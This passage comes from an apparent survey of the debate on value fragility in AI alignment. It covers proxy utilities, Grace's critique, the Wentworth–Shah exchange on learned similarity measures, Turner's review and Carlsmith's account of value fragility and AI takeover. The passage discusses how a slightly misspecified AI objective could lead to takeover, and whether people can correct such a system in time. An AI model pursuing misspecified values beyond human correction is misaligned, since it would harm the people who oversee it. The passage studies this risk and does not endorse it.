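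The essay *On the fragility of values* separates these questions. It considers an agent that maximises U + W, where U is the true utility and W is some other term. If W's influence is only about one unit, and one unit is small on the scale of U, the outcome is still good. The essay concludes that values are fragile while someone is still defining them but fairly robust once someone has spelled them out completely. The uniform bound supports the claim about completed values, because adding a term that varies by at most w can reduce the true utility achieved by at most w. A commenter objects that something left out of the goal does not necessarily disappear, since the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it. The same objection applies to the theorem about omitted attributes.

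Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), doubts the argument for fragility. She first argues that the standard examples leave something out entirely, a mistake people make when they write a definition by hand, such as describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learns from many examples makes different mistakes, and most faces it generates look like faces. The theory supports this distinction, since errors in how much to value something usually do less harm than errors in what to value. It does not show that learned values have only small errors, especially in the unusual states that an optimiser searches for.

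Grace also argues that the usual story has a system taking control suddenly, with its values fixed forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people keep correcting them, the outcome depends on whether correction keeps pace with that influence. Most of the theorems do not address this, because they compare optimal policies for fixed rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on repeatedly updating the proxy supports Grace, but it assumes that people can intervene quickly enough, which is the point in dispute.

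John Wentworth replied that the real difficulty is deciding what counts as "slightly". Two descriptions that seem similar to a person may be far apart in the terms a machine uses, and nobody knows which measure of distance matters. Rohin Shah answered that machine learning seems good at learning such measures. Wentworth disagreed, because a network can predict images well without its measure of similarity matching people's. Shah agreed that freezing a learned set of values and then greatly increasing the system's capabilities would be reasonably likely to go badly, but he expected the system to keep learning. STARC distances give a precise answer to Wentworth's question in a finite MDP, but computing one requires the true reward, which nobody has for human values.

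Alex Turner later reviewed the exchange and argued that the two sides were often discussing different questions. Fragility measures sensitivity to errors, so it depends on which errors one considers and on how the system pursues its goal. The same flawed goal may be disastrous for a system that maximises it but tolerable for a quantilizer.

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) defines value fragility as the tendency of slightly different values to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Carlsmith adds that, without further assumptions about the facts, the argument would apply to differences between people's values as well as to differences between people and machines. The fork is fragile in this sense because an error of 0.006 permanently sends the agent down a different road, though the agent still earns 99 per cent of the return. To show that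 the future would be worthless, the argument must also establish that the other road is bad, which does not follow from a small difference in values.
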